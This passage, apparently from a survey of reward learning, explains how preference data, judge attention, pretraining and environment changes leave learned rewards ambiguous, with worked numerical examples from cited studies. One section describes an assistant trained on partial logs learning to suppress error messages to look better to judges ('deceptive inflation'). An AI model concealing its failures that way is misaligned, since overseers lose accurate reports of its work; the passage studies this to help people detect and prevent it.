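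These two changes are fairly harmless for ranking the answers to one prompt, because they also preserve the order of the bottom 1% points. But they make it impossible to tell how large the disagreement is, or whether one prompt is more contentious than another. The problem is much worse with only a single pair of answers. With means of 2 and 1, spreads of 0.2 and 1.4 also give 76%, as do spreads of 1.4 and 0.2. The cautious rule would pick the first answer in the first case and the second answer in the second. A network can only infer the spreads by generalising from other prompts.

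Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per response, each recording whether the response is better than a fixed standard, are enough to determine both its mean and its spread. Suppose the standards are at 0 and 1. If a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If it passes the lower one only 69% of the time and the higher one still 50%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. In their experiments, existing reward models and language-model judges supplied the extra labels, with the standards set at chosen points in the range of their scores, so the resulting scale is well defined but comes from those models.

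Pairwise comparisons can also hide what kinds of judge made them. Suppose half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, though now everybody's second choice is A instead of B. If nobody records which judge made which choice, the two populations produce identical data. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise preferences do not, in general, identify the types of judge, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

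### A tiny change in group sizes

In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of people each have one firm preference and otherwise choose at random. The first always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. If the groups are the same size and all pairs are equally common, the three answers have equal Borda counts.

Suppose 3,000 people are split into groups of 998, 1,001 and 1,001. A's average win rate against the other two is 50.025%, C's is 50% and B's is 49.975%, so A has the highest reward, and a policy that simply maximises reward will always write A. If four people move into the first group, making the sizes 1,002, 999 and 999, B has the highest reward and the policy will always write B, which changes the assistant's answer for everyone.

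Munos and colleagues contrast this with the Nash equilibrium, which gives each answer a probability of about one third in both cases. Its probabilities change smoothly with the sizes of the groups. They consider this closer to the diversity of people's preferences.

However, the jump depends on maximising the reward without restraint. The fitted scores hardly move, and A's lead over B in the first case is about 0.0013. If the starting model writes each answer a third of the time and the KL penalty has β = 1, the trained policy will still write each about a third of the time. β would have to be as low as 0.0005 for A's share to reach 75%. So the example is a good reason not to read much into which answer scores highest, but it is a weaker objection to the scores themselves, which correctly show that the group has almost no collective preference.

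### Uneven attention

One person with one set of values can produce the same pattern of labels as a divided group. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, published in July 2026, models the log-odds of a judge's choice as the gap in reward between two options multiplied by the judge's attention to the pair. Unequal attention causes problems even when the judge doesn't favor either option by default.

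A Bradley–Terry reward can fit exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. For example, the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to C. Labelers who attend equally to every pair preserve this property, because their attention only changes the reward's scale, but attention that varies between pairs generally breaks it.

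Suppose a judge who thought carefully would give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The judge's attention is 2 when comparing B with C, whose difference is easy to see, 0.4 when comparing A with B, and 0.2 when comparing A with C.

| Pair | Gap in reward | Attention | Log-odds | Win rate of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
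| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The judge picks the better answer more often than not in every pair. But if the pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. B has the higher Borda count because it wins its easy comparison so often.

A divided group could produce exactly these win rates if 48% of people ranked the answers A, B, C, 12% ranked them A, C, B, and 40% ranked them B, C, A. Putting B first is arguably a fair compromise for that group, but it is wrong for the inattentive judge. The company cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether they came from a divided group or an inattentive judge.

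This matters most for faults that are hard to see. If an answer is fluent but subtly misleading, judges may split 50–50 between it and an honest one, and the fitted reward will score the two equally. More labels help only slowly, since halving judges' attention when it is already low roughly quadruples the number a developer needs to find out which answer is better.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* tests for this pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. The analysis excludes ties and rarely compared pairs, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds forms loops that no set of scores could represent, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

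The excess is real but very small. After correction for noise, the best single set of scores loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. The data also pool votes across many people and prompts, which, according to the paper, can create loops even when voters pay attention. Because the scores are for whole models, averaging over many answers could hide larger loops among the answers to a single prompt.

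### Judges who see only part of the work

Careful judges make mistakes too if they can't see what the AI did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues consider an assistant that installs software while the judge sees only a log. The judge forms a belief about what probably happened and compares logs by how good the result would be on average under that belief. If the log depends only on what happened, a reward model fitted in the standard way learns how good the assistant's behaviour looks to the judge.

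Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and skipping it is worth 0. A failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and a failure that the assistant conceals by suppressing the message is worth −7. Attempts succeed half the time. A success produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors. A concealed failure and a skipped installation both leave an empty log. A judge who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a concealed failure, so they value the empty log at 0.1 × −7 = −0.7.

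An honest attempt averages (10 − 5) / 2 = 2.5. An attempt that suppresses errors is really worth (10 − 7) / 2 = 1.5, but the judge's comparisons imply a value of (10 − 0.7) / 2 = 4.65. Training will therefore teach the assistant to hide errors, unless the judge thinks an empty log means a concealed failure more than about 71% of the time.

Judges can also be too suspicious. If they assume that a silent log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant may learn to print long logs that they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and they call the first failure *deceptive inflation*. They prove that when the log depends only on what happened, a policy that is optimal for the fitted reward but not for the true one must show at least one of these failures, compared with a policy that is optimal for the true reward but not for the fitted one.

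A developer who knew the judge's beliefs could correct for them only partly. The judge's choices reveal the average value of the possibilities behind each log, so the developer can't distinguish between sets of values that give the same averages. If the judge believes that 10% of successful installations involved suppressing errors, then valuing both kinds of success at 10 gives an average of 10. Valuing the honest kind at 0 and the other at 100 gives the same average, but a policy trained on those values would strongly favor suppressing errors. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

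In some tasks the ambiguity disappears, and Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred values. They also tested the correction on four toy cases with a simulated judge. It found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The standard method found the best policy in none.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. Real judges don't have a probability for everything that might have happened on a computer. In a well-known case, people watching a video gave a robot hand good marks because they thought it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew what they thought could treat the good marks as approval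 of grasping. Lang and Forré show that this inference works when judges' beliefs about what they see vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. They suggest, but have not tested, that a large AI model's internal representations could supply the features.

### What people want and how they err

Every correction described so far assumes something about how judges go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a machine could instead learn people's values and errors together from their behavior alone.

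They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observed policy is p(R). The difficulty is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Consider a beginner who loses at chess. Most people would say that she wanted to win and played badly. But her moves also fit each of these descriptions:

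- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to make exactly the moves that she made.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces those moves regardless.
- She wants to lose, and her planner does the opposite of what a beginner's planner would do with that goal.

More data cannot rule out these descriptions. Watching an expert in other buildings can reveal how much they mind a spill, but only if the observer knows how the expert chooses. Even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, all the descriptions still fit. Whatever a machine then does on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

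Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any correct pair contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the first two descriptions add almost nothing to that, so they are close to the simplest possible. The third is barely longer than the sensible description, because it only reverses the sign of the reward twice, once in the reward itself and once inside the planner.

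They argue that the sensible description is much longer because it must specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to specify exactly how much of each price was a mistake.

This last step is the weakest, and they present it as a conjecture. If something like wants and plans really does produce human behaviour, a sensible description may be the shortest way to generate that behaviour, even if it is long. The argument might also imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics, since a physicist could "explain" the universe with a law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people accept that conclusion.

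But the double reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it matters more here than a similar redundancy would in physics. Either description is enough to predict the chess player's next move, but somebody who wants to help her has to know whether she is trying to win.

People regularly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they did not get from observing behaviour. They argue that a machine needs such assumptions too, and that a modest set might be enough for it to learn the rest from data.

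The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the answer judges choose more often is the better one. Methods that allow for unreliable judges also need an assumption about the judges. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates rewards and each judge's competence together, describes an earlier method called Crowd-BT as a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with the reward and one with its negative. A judge's reliability is the weight on the first. Reversing the sign of every reward and swapping each judge's two weights would leave the predicted choices exactly the same, so choosing between the two versions requires assuming that most judges are trying to pick the better answer.

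That assumption is easy to accept, but others are more contentious, and Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect this. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational choice in a famous puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Even the order of survey questions can affect how people describe their own values. A reward inferred using such judgements partly reflects the culture and circumstances of the people who made them. If such an assumption is wrong, the machine may be confidently wrong, because the data will not contradict the assumption.

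Evidence from outside the original comparisons can narrow the range of plausible assumptions. A company could show some judges the full record of what the assistant did, or give them an hour instead of a minute, and see how many change their choice. Treating the later choice as the better guide to their values is still a normative assumption, but most of the judges would probably accept it.

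## What the pretrained model supplies where the preference data are silent

Even if judges agree with one another, choose carefully and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, their comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of the answers that a reward model will score. Its scores for the rest depend on the pretrained language model, the random seed and the training procedure.

### How a starting point survives training

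A reward might have two adjustable weights, a × accuracy + b × length. In every pair the judges see, one answer is a step more accurate and also a step longer, and they choose it 73% of the time. The data therefore determine that a + b = 1, but not how that total is divided between the two weights.

The standard training method, gradient descent, divides it anyway. The method repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to that weight's effect on the loss. Here both weights have the same effect, so they always change by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. The last column of the table gives each model's prediction for a new pair, in which one answer is a step more accurate but a step shorter than the other.

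| Starting weights (accuracy, length) | Fitted weights | Predicted win rate in the data | Predicted win rate of the accurate, shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 73% | 69% |
| 0, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 73% | 31% |

Like the word counter, all three models fit their data perfectly, and only pairs in which accuracy and length do not increase together could make them agree. Starting from zero is not neutral either, because that model ends up giving a step of padding the same reward as a step of accuracy.

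In practice, a reward model starts with billions of weights from a language model. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), developers build reward models this way because the language model already has the understanding of meaning that the task needs. Fine-tuning also depends on the random seed, which affects the initial values of any new weights and the order of the training examples (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025).

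### Equal accuracy, different scores

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it produces models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) showed that reward model training is underspecified. The researchers trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and selected the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

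At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the 25 models that judged helpfulness were correct on an average of 69.2% of held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. The table shows how often two of these models ranked the same answer first among several.

| Answers to choose from | Same pretrained copy | Different pretrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 81% |
| 4 | 75% | 67% |
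| 16 | 55% | 44% |
| 32 | 47% | 35% |

Reward models built on different copies of the pretrained model disagreed more than those built on the same copy, even though the copies had the same design and the same source of text. With 220 million parameters, reward models from different copies agreed on the best of 16 answers 41% of the time. Increasing the models' size hardly reduced the disagreement.

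Some of this disagreement is harmless, because several of the 32 answers may be almost equally good, and the scores suggest that they often are. When a reward model picked the best of 32 answers, it scored that answer 1.7 points higher than a random one. Reward models from the same pretrained copy scored it higher by 89% of that margin, and those from other copies by 81%. The models therefore agreed on most of the improvement, but each one overrated the answers it chose, and models from the same copy shared some of that error.

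Later work finds the same variation in newer models. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compares ten reward models trained under identical conditions, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores is harmless, so the useful measure is the gap between the accepted and the rejected answer. Across the ten models, the variance of this gap averaged 2.37 for chat but only 0.09 for reasoning problems. Chance therefore seems to matter most for conversation, where developers depend most on human preferences. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also finds that the gap varies substantially among ten reward models that share a Gemma base model and a preference dataset.

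### Scoring every word

The token study by Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Preference data barely cover this case, since few datasets can contain many comparisons of one-word answers to such questions.

The researchers compared the scores with human judgements from EloEverything, a website where volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a reward model and the volunteers was 0.29, meaning they ordered roughly 65% of pairs the same way. Between two reward models it was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so the true correlation with human judgements is probably higher than 0.29. But the reward models agreed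 more with one another than with the volunteers, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

The wording of the question also affected the results. When it asked for the best or greatest thing, scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the ten models individually. People similarly attend to the attractions when asked which of two holidays they would prefer, and to the drawbacks when asked which they would cancel. Developers nearly always ask labellers which answer is better, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this leaves reward models less able to tell bad answers from worse ones.

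The results for identity terms are more troubling. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. In a search for longer answers, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring replies to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. If a reward model had only learned to associate a group with bad things, it should score the group's name highly as an answer to the "worst" question, so these models seem to penalise any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, as when someone has asked for something hateful. If so, the comparisons contain too few harmless uses for the models to learn to tell them from hateful ones.

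They also found signs that pretraining influenced the scores. More common words tended to score higher, and in several models this held even after accounting for positive words being more common. The choice of base model by itself accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. But once the analysis included each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard, the base model explained little additional variation. Developers had also used different data and methods, so comparing the finished models could not isolate the effect of the base model.

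### The same comparisons on different starting models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and six co-authors approached the problem in three steps. First, they gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Some of the models were built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The researchers looked at how the models ranked words from a psychologists' dictionary of two broad kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

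Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) was 0.40 to 0.43, which the team calls medium. If ranks were normally distributed, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random result from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The averages for Gemma-based models were 5 and 0.

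The questions about the worst thing checked whether a model scored some kinds of words highly as answers to any question. For these two kinds, the pattern reversed when the question was reversed, as one would expect if the scores reflected approval. The results were less clear for a second dictionary, of moral terms. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher as answers to both questions, so that difference may have little to do with values.

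Next, the team looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave probabilities to agency and communion words that differed in the same way, both before and after the developers had trained them to follow instructions. The team also treated the difference between the two models as a reward. As in direct preference optimisation, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is the reward that would turn one model into the other. Used alone, this ratio exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever write, so the team weighted it by the average probability:

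score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the Gemma model's probability for the word and q is the Llama model's. Suppose "freedom" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and a scrap of computer code has probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion. The unweighted ratios are 1.6 and 6.9, so the code would come first. The weighted scores are 0.48 and almost exactly zero.

For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest except for a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap between the two words generally grew with model size.

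In a final controlled experiment, the team trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical comparisons and settings. One dataset had about 77,000 comparisons, and the team took samples of 13,000 to 106,000 from another. During training on the first dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed as each moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for words like "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy". About a third of the way through training, the rankings settled, and the remaining gap did not close.

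The final gap depended on the number of comparisons and very little on their source. The team concludes that about 100,000 or more were needed to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, leaned more towards communion than Gemma's and remained different from the Llama-based ones at every dataset size. Two public reward models by another developer still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text and may have preserved its leanings as well.

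This is stronger evidence against treating a reward model as a measure of its judges' values than any finding about sampling, because the judges, pairs and labels were all the same. But the experiment used only one-word answers, two kinds of value, and models of 2 or 3 billion parameters. The team adjusted only a small set of added weights, and full training might have moved the models further from their starting points. Two reward models that rank "love" and "freedom" differently might still agree on how to answer a question about tax or a sick dog.

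Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, asked language models what a speaker would say about a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight the answers gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained all eight combinations of two base models, two preference datasets and two algorithms. As expected, the dataset that stresses truthfulness and following instructions increased the weight on information, and the one that stresses harmlessness increased the weight on kindness. But most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the Qwen model remained more informative than the Llama model whichever dataset it had trained on.

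That result concerns trained policies, which the KL penalty keeps close to their starting model regardless of the reward. So pretraining can affect a chat assistant in two ways, through the model the developer starts from and through the reward used to train it.

### Bias or background knowledge?

One can describe the base model's influence as contamination. A reward model has two training distributions, the comparisons and the far larger body of text used to pretrain its base model, and nobody assembled that text to record what the judges value. On this reading, a company that switches its base model from Gemma to Llama changes the values in its reward model without consulting anyone.

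The other reading is that pretraining supplies knowledge of human values that no practical number of comparisons could. People wrote most of the pretraining text, and it is full of praise, blame, advice and argument. A few tens of thousands of comparisons can train a model that already represents cruelty to score it low, but they could hardly teach a network with no pretraining what cruelty is.

Experiments that remove the human labels give this second reading some support. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had pretrained models label the comparisons. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels and adds or revises one at a time. The goal is a set with no contradictions (such as A being better than B and B better than A) in which the model can predict each label from all the others. On pairs of answers to everyday requests, a model trained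 on these labels agreed with the majority of four human judges 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for one trained on labels from individual crowdworkers.

The researchers then trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled by a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with a reward model based on Anthropic's human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, which may share some of the pretrained model's biases. Even so, the human labels added surprisingly little to what the pretrained model could supply when prompted to look for helpful, harmless and honest answers.

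The same paper shows that although pretraining can supply common values, it can't reveal that particular people depart from them. The researchers imagined somebody who likes poems about the sun, and built a dataset in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned it. When asked only which poem was better, the pretrained model labelled the pairs no more accurately than chance.

The pretrained model is also less reliable for people who appear less often in its training text. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used the same algorithm to infer how people in 13 countries would answer survey questions, and put the inferred answers in a prompt as examples. With these examples, a Llama model predicted the most common answer to new questions 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey answers. But the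 inferred examples did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia over naming the country alone, and they made predictions for Brazil worse. Mahbub and colleagues warn that patterns in text are only a proxy for what people value, especially in regions with little presence on the internet.

Even when a pretrained model represents the right concept, training may select a different one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort political statements by whether they were true. Most of the methods they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead, because that feature was more prominent in the model. Human comparisons can correct such a mistake only if they include enough pairs in which the two features favor different responses.

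The table of starting weights explains why both readings can be right. A start that favours accuracy is background knowledge and a start that favours length is bias, but both fit the comparisons equally well, so telling which one a developer has takes evidence about people's values from outside the dataset. For widely shared values, such evidence mostly supports the background-knowledge reading, but it does so less for minorities and unusual tastes. People disagree about whether love or freedom is greater, so neither ranking is plainly a mistake. But a reward model's scores for the two still depend partly on which company's language model the developer downloaded, and if the judges changed their minds, the scores would change only if the new comparisons happened to bear on that question.

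It also matters whose values the reward model is supposed to represent. If it is supposed to represent the labellers' values, anything inherited from pretraining comes from a source other than their judgments. If it is supposed to represent the values of people in general, web text may be better evidence than the choices of 40 contractors, although it overrepresents people who write a lot online.

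Developers can look for answers that the comparisons did not settle by training reward models from several base models on the same data and checking where their scores diverge. They could then ask people about those answers. Mahbub and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. When they added four real survey answers for Nigeria, on the questions where the inferred answers were least certain, accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%. It was 42% when the four questions were chosen at random.

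This approach can't find errors that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models with different pretraining seeds and used the average to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model scored these summaries higher than the starting policy's in 90% of cases, compared with 85% when they used a single reward model to pick. But when they trained summarization policies with reinforcement learning, the summaries grew much longer with each of the five models and about doubled in length with their average. The summaries that human judges had preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they had rejected.

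## Whether a learned reward carries over to a new environment

A learner with unlimited data and no biases from pretraining can still go wrong when the environment changes. Suppose that in training a risky action leads to state X or state Y with equal chance, while a safe option always gives a reward of 0.4. The true reward is 1 for X and 0 for Y. The learner sees only how often an expert takes each option, and it infers a reward of 0 for X and 1 for Y. The environment then changes so that the risky action leads to X 90% of the time.

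| Average reward | X 50% likely | X 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Risky action, learned reward | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Safe option | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In training, the risky action beats the safe option by 0.1 under both rewards, so you can't tell from the expert's choices which reward is right. The two rewards differ by a successor redistribution, which doesn't change which action is best while the odds stay the same. In the new environment, an agent that maximises the learned reward takes the safe option and gives up 0.5 each time. An agent that copied the expert would have done better, even though Ng and Russell recommended learning rewards for situations like this one, where copied behaviour might no longer be best.

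### How small a change is enough

Skalse and colleagues prove that data of this kind put no limit on how wrong the learned reward can be. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the training behaviour perfectly and gives those actions exactly those average rewards in the new environment.

The proof needs only two equations per action. To fit the training data, the rewards x for X and y for Y must satisfy 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. To give the risky action an average reward of L in the new environment, they must satisfy 0.9x + 0.1y = L. Because the two sets of probabilities differ, the equations have a solution for every L. For L = 0.1, the solution is the learned reward in the table. For L = −100, x is about −125 and y is about 126.

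The change in the environment can also be tiny. If X becomes 51% likely, rewards of −9.5 for X and 10.5 for Y still fit the training data, but the risky action's average reward is now 0.3, which is less than the safe option's. Skalse measures the gap between two rewards with a distance from 0 to 1, which bounds how much an agent can lose by maximising one instead of the other. Some of the rewards that fit the training data are as far apart as possible in the new environment, however the expert behaves in training and however slightly the dynamics change.

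For example, when a robot on a slippery grid moves right, it is equally likely to land on the square to its right or on the square just above or below that one. One reward function might give a reward of 1 for each of these three squares, while another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1 for moving right. If both also give the opposite rewards for the matching squares on the left, every move has the same average reward under either function on the slippery floor. On a dry floor the robot always lands where it aims, so it should go right under the first function and left under the second.

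Rewards of −9.5 and 10.5 look extreme beside a safe option worth 0.4, and a developer may be able to rule them out. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the risky action averages between 0.49 and 0.51 when X is 51% likely, and every candidate still recommends it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action, and that the expert keeps some randomness in its choices. If the expert is optimal under the learned reward, the loss in a new environment is then at most a constant times

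D² × sin²(θ)

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the developer considers possible. The angle θ compares the potential-shaping changes that are undetectable in one environment with those that are undetectable in the other, and it is close to zero when the transition probabilities are similar. So a reward from a single expert does transfer to nearby environments, provided somebody has limited the possible rewards in advance. The expert's behaviour can't supply that limit.

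### A different discount factor

An agent can become more or less patient while its environment stays the same. In the earlier three-state example, potential shaping changed the rewards on the route through the middle from 0 and 1 to 9 and −9, and left the direct route at 0.6. This changed no choice at a discount factor of 0.9. If the factor drops to 0.5, the route through the middle is worth 0.5 under the original reward and 4.5 under the shaped one, so an agent with the original reward takes the direct route, while one with the shaped reward still goes through the middle.

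| Return with a discount factor of 0.5 | Through the middle | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Shaped reward | 9 − 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 0.6 |

The direct route is now better, but an agent with the shaped reward still goes through the middle state. The early bonus and the later penalty cancel only at the discount factor used to construct them. At any other factor, the shaped return through the middle state is off by the potential times the difference between the factors, which here is 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4. Even a small difference matters if the potential is large enough. With a potential of −40 on the middle state and a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the shaped return through that state is 0.49, while the true return is 0.89.

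Skalse proves that this can happen in every environment where actions have some effect on what happens next. If the expert's behaviour can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping, a reward learned from it isn't guaranteed to lead to good choices at any other discount factor. The distance between two rewards that both fit the behaviour can again reach its maximum of 1.

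A common remedy is to pick one reward from the group by convention. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which studies transfer to new dynamics and discount factors. They fix the average one-step reward that a chosen reference policy would earn in each state, which makes the reward unique and leaves only a statistical problem. They show that estimating the reward and the new policy together, rather than the reward first, removes the main effect of one kind of estimation error. Their experiments with a sepsis treatment simulator agree with the theory.

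But the transferred reward can be wrong if the convention is false. Suppose an analyst assumes that the step from the middle to the end has a reward of 0. To fit the expert's behavior, the step from the start to the middle must then have a reward of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.5, the route through the middle returns 0.9 and looks better than the direct one. The transferred reward is well defined, but it gives the wrong answer because the assumption about the middle was false. The guarantee also requires the original data to cover the states and actions that the best policy in the new environment would visit.

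### Rewards on states alone

The strongest negative result applies only when the reward depends on an action's outcome. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, the learner can't redistribute reward between outcomes, and it would give the risky action 0.5. Restricting the reward this way helps only if the true reward has the same form. If people care whether X or Y happens, the risky action should be worth 0.9 once X is 90% likely, and the learned reward of 0.5 is out of date.

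Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and let the reward depend on the state alone. Their algorithm trains one network to tell an expert's steps from an agent's, while the agent learns to make steps that the network mistakes for the expert's. The network's score for a step from s to s′ has the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

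and only g serves as the reward afterwards. The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb shaping that would otherwise end up in the reward.

In random environments with 16 states, this method recovered the true reward. When Fu and colleagues let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, the learned reward measured how good each action was in the training environment, and policies trained on it in a new environment did little better than random ones. They also taught a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Policies trained on the state-only reward turned the ant around and made it crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130 on average. A policy that had copied the expert scored −59, and one trained on the true reward scored 316.

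Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment doesn't change. On a standard task with a running "half-cheetah", agents scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,839 without the restriction. A state-only reward also fits some human values badly. Many people think that breaking a promise is wrong even if everyone ends up in the same position, and a reward on states can represent this only if the state includes a record of the promise.

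Fu and colleagues give a proof that state-only rewards transfer to all dynamics if the training environment links all its states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The proof works when each action has only one possible result. It fails when results are random, because it assumes that all the possible next states must have the same potential, whereas the expert's behaviour requires only that the average potential be the same for each action.

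The case of X and Y is an example of this gap. If the rewards are attached to the states themselves, the agent returns to the start after each round, and it occasionally stays in place for a step, then all the states are linked. But swapping the rewards of X and Y still changes none of the expert's choices.

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) replace the condition about links with one about the matrix P, which gives the probability that the expert moves from one state to another. The *rank* of P minus the identity matrix (its number of independent rows) must be one less than the number of states. Using random matrix theory, they show that large environments drawn at random almost always satisfy this. They conclude that transfer fails because training is unstable. They propose learning the reward with a reinforcement learning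 algorithm that trains only on its current behaviour, then applying the reward in the new environment with one that reuses old experience.

The modified example of X and Y also meets this condition, so the condition can't be sufficient. It depends only on how the expert moves, not on what the other actions would have done. A sufficient condition compares the actions with one another, and in the example the choice of action matters only in the start state. Random environments would almost certainly meet this stricter condition too, so Zhang and colleagues may be right about them. But in most of those environments every state can lead to every other in one step, which is rarely true of a building or a computer.

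### Experts in more than one environment

We can also remove the ambiguity by watching people with the same goals act in different circumstances. Suppose a second expert faces the risky action when X is 90% likely. If the experts make occasional mistakes, we can infer from how often they choose the action that it is worth 0.5 on average in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. Only rewards of 1 for X and 0 for Y produce both averages.

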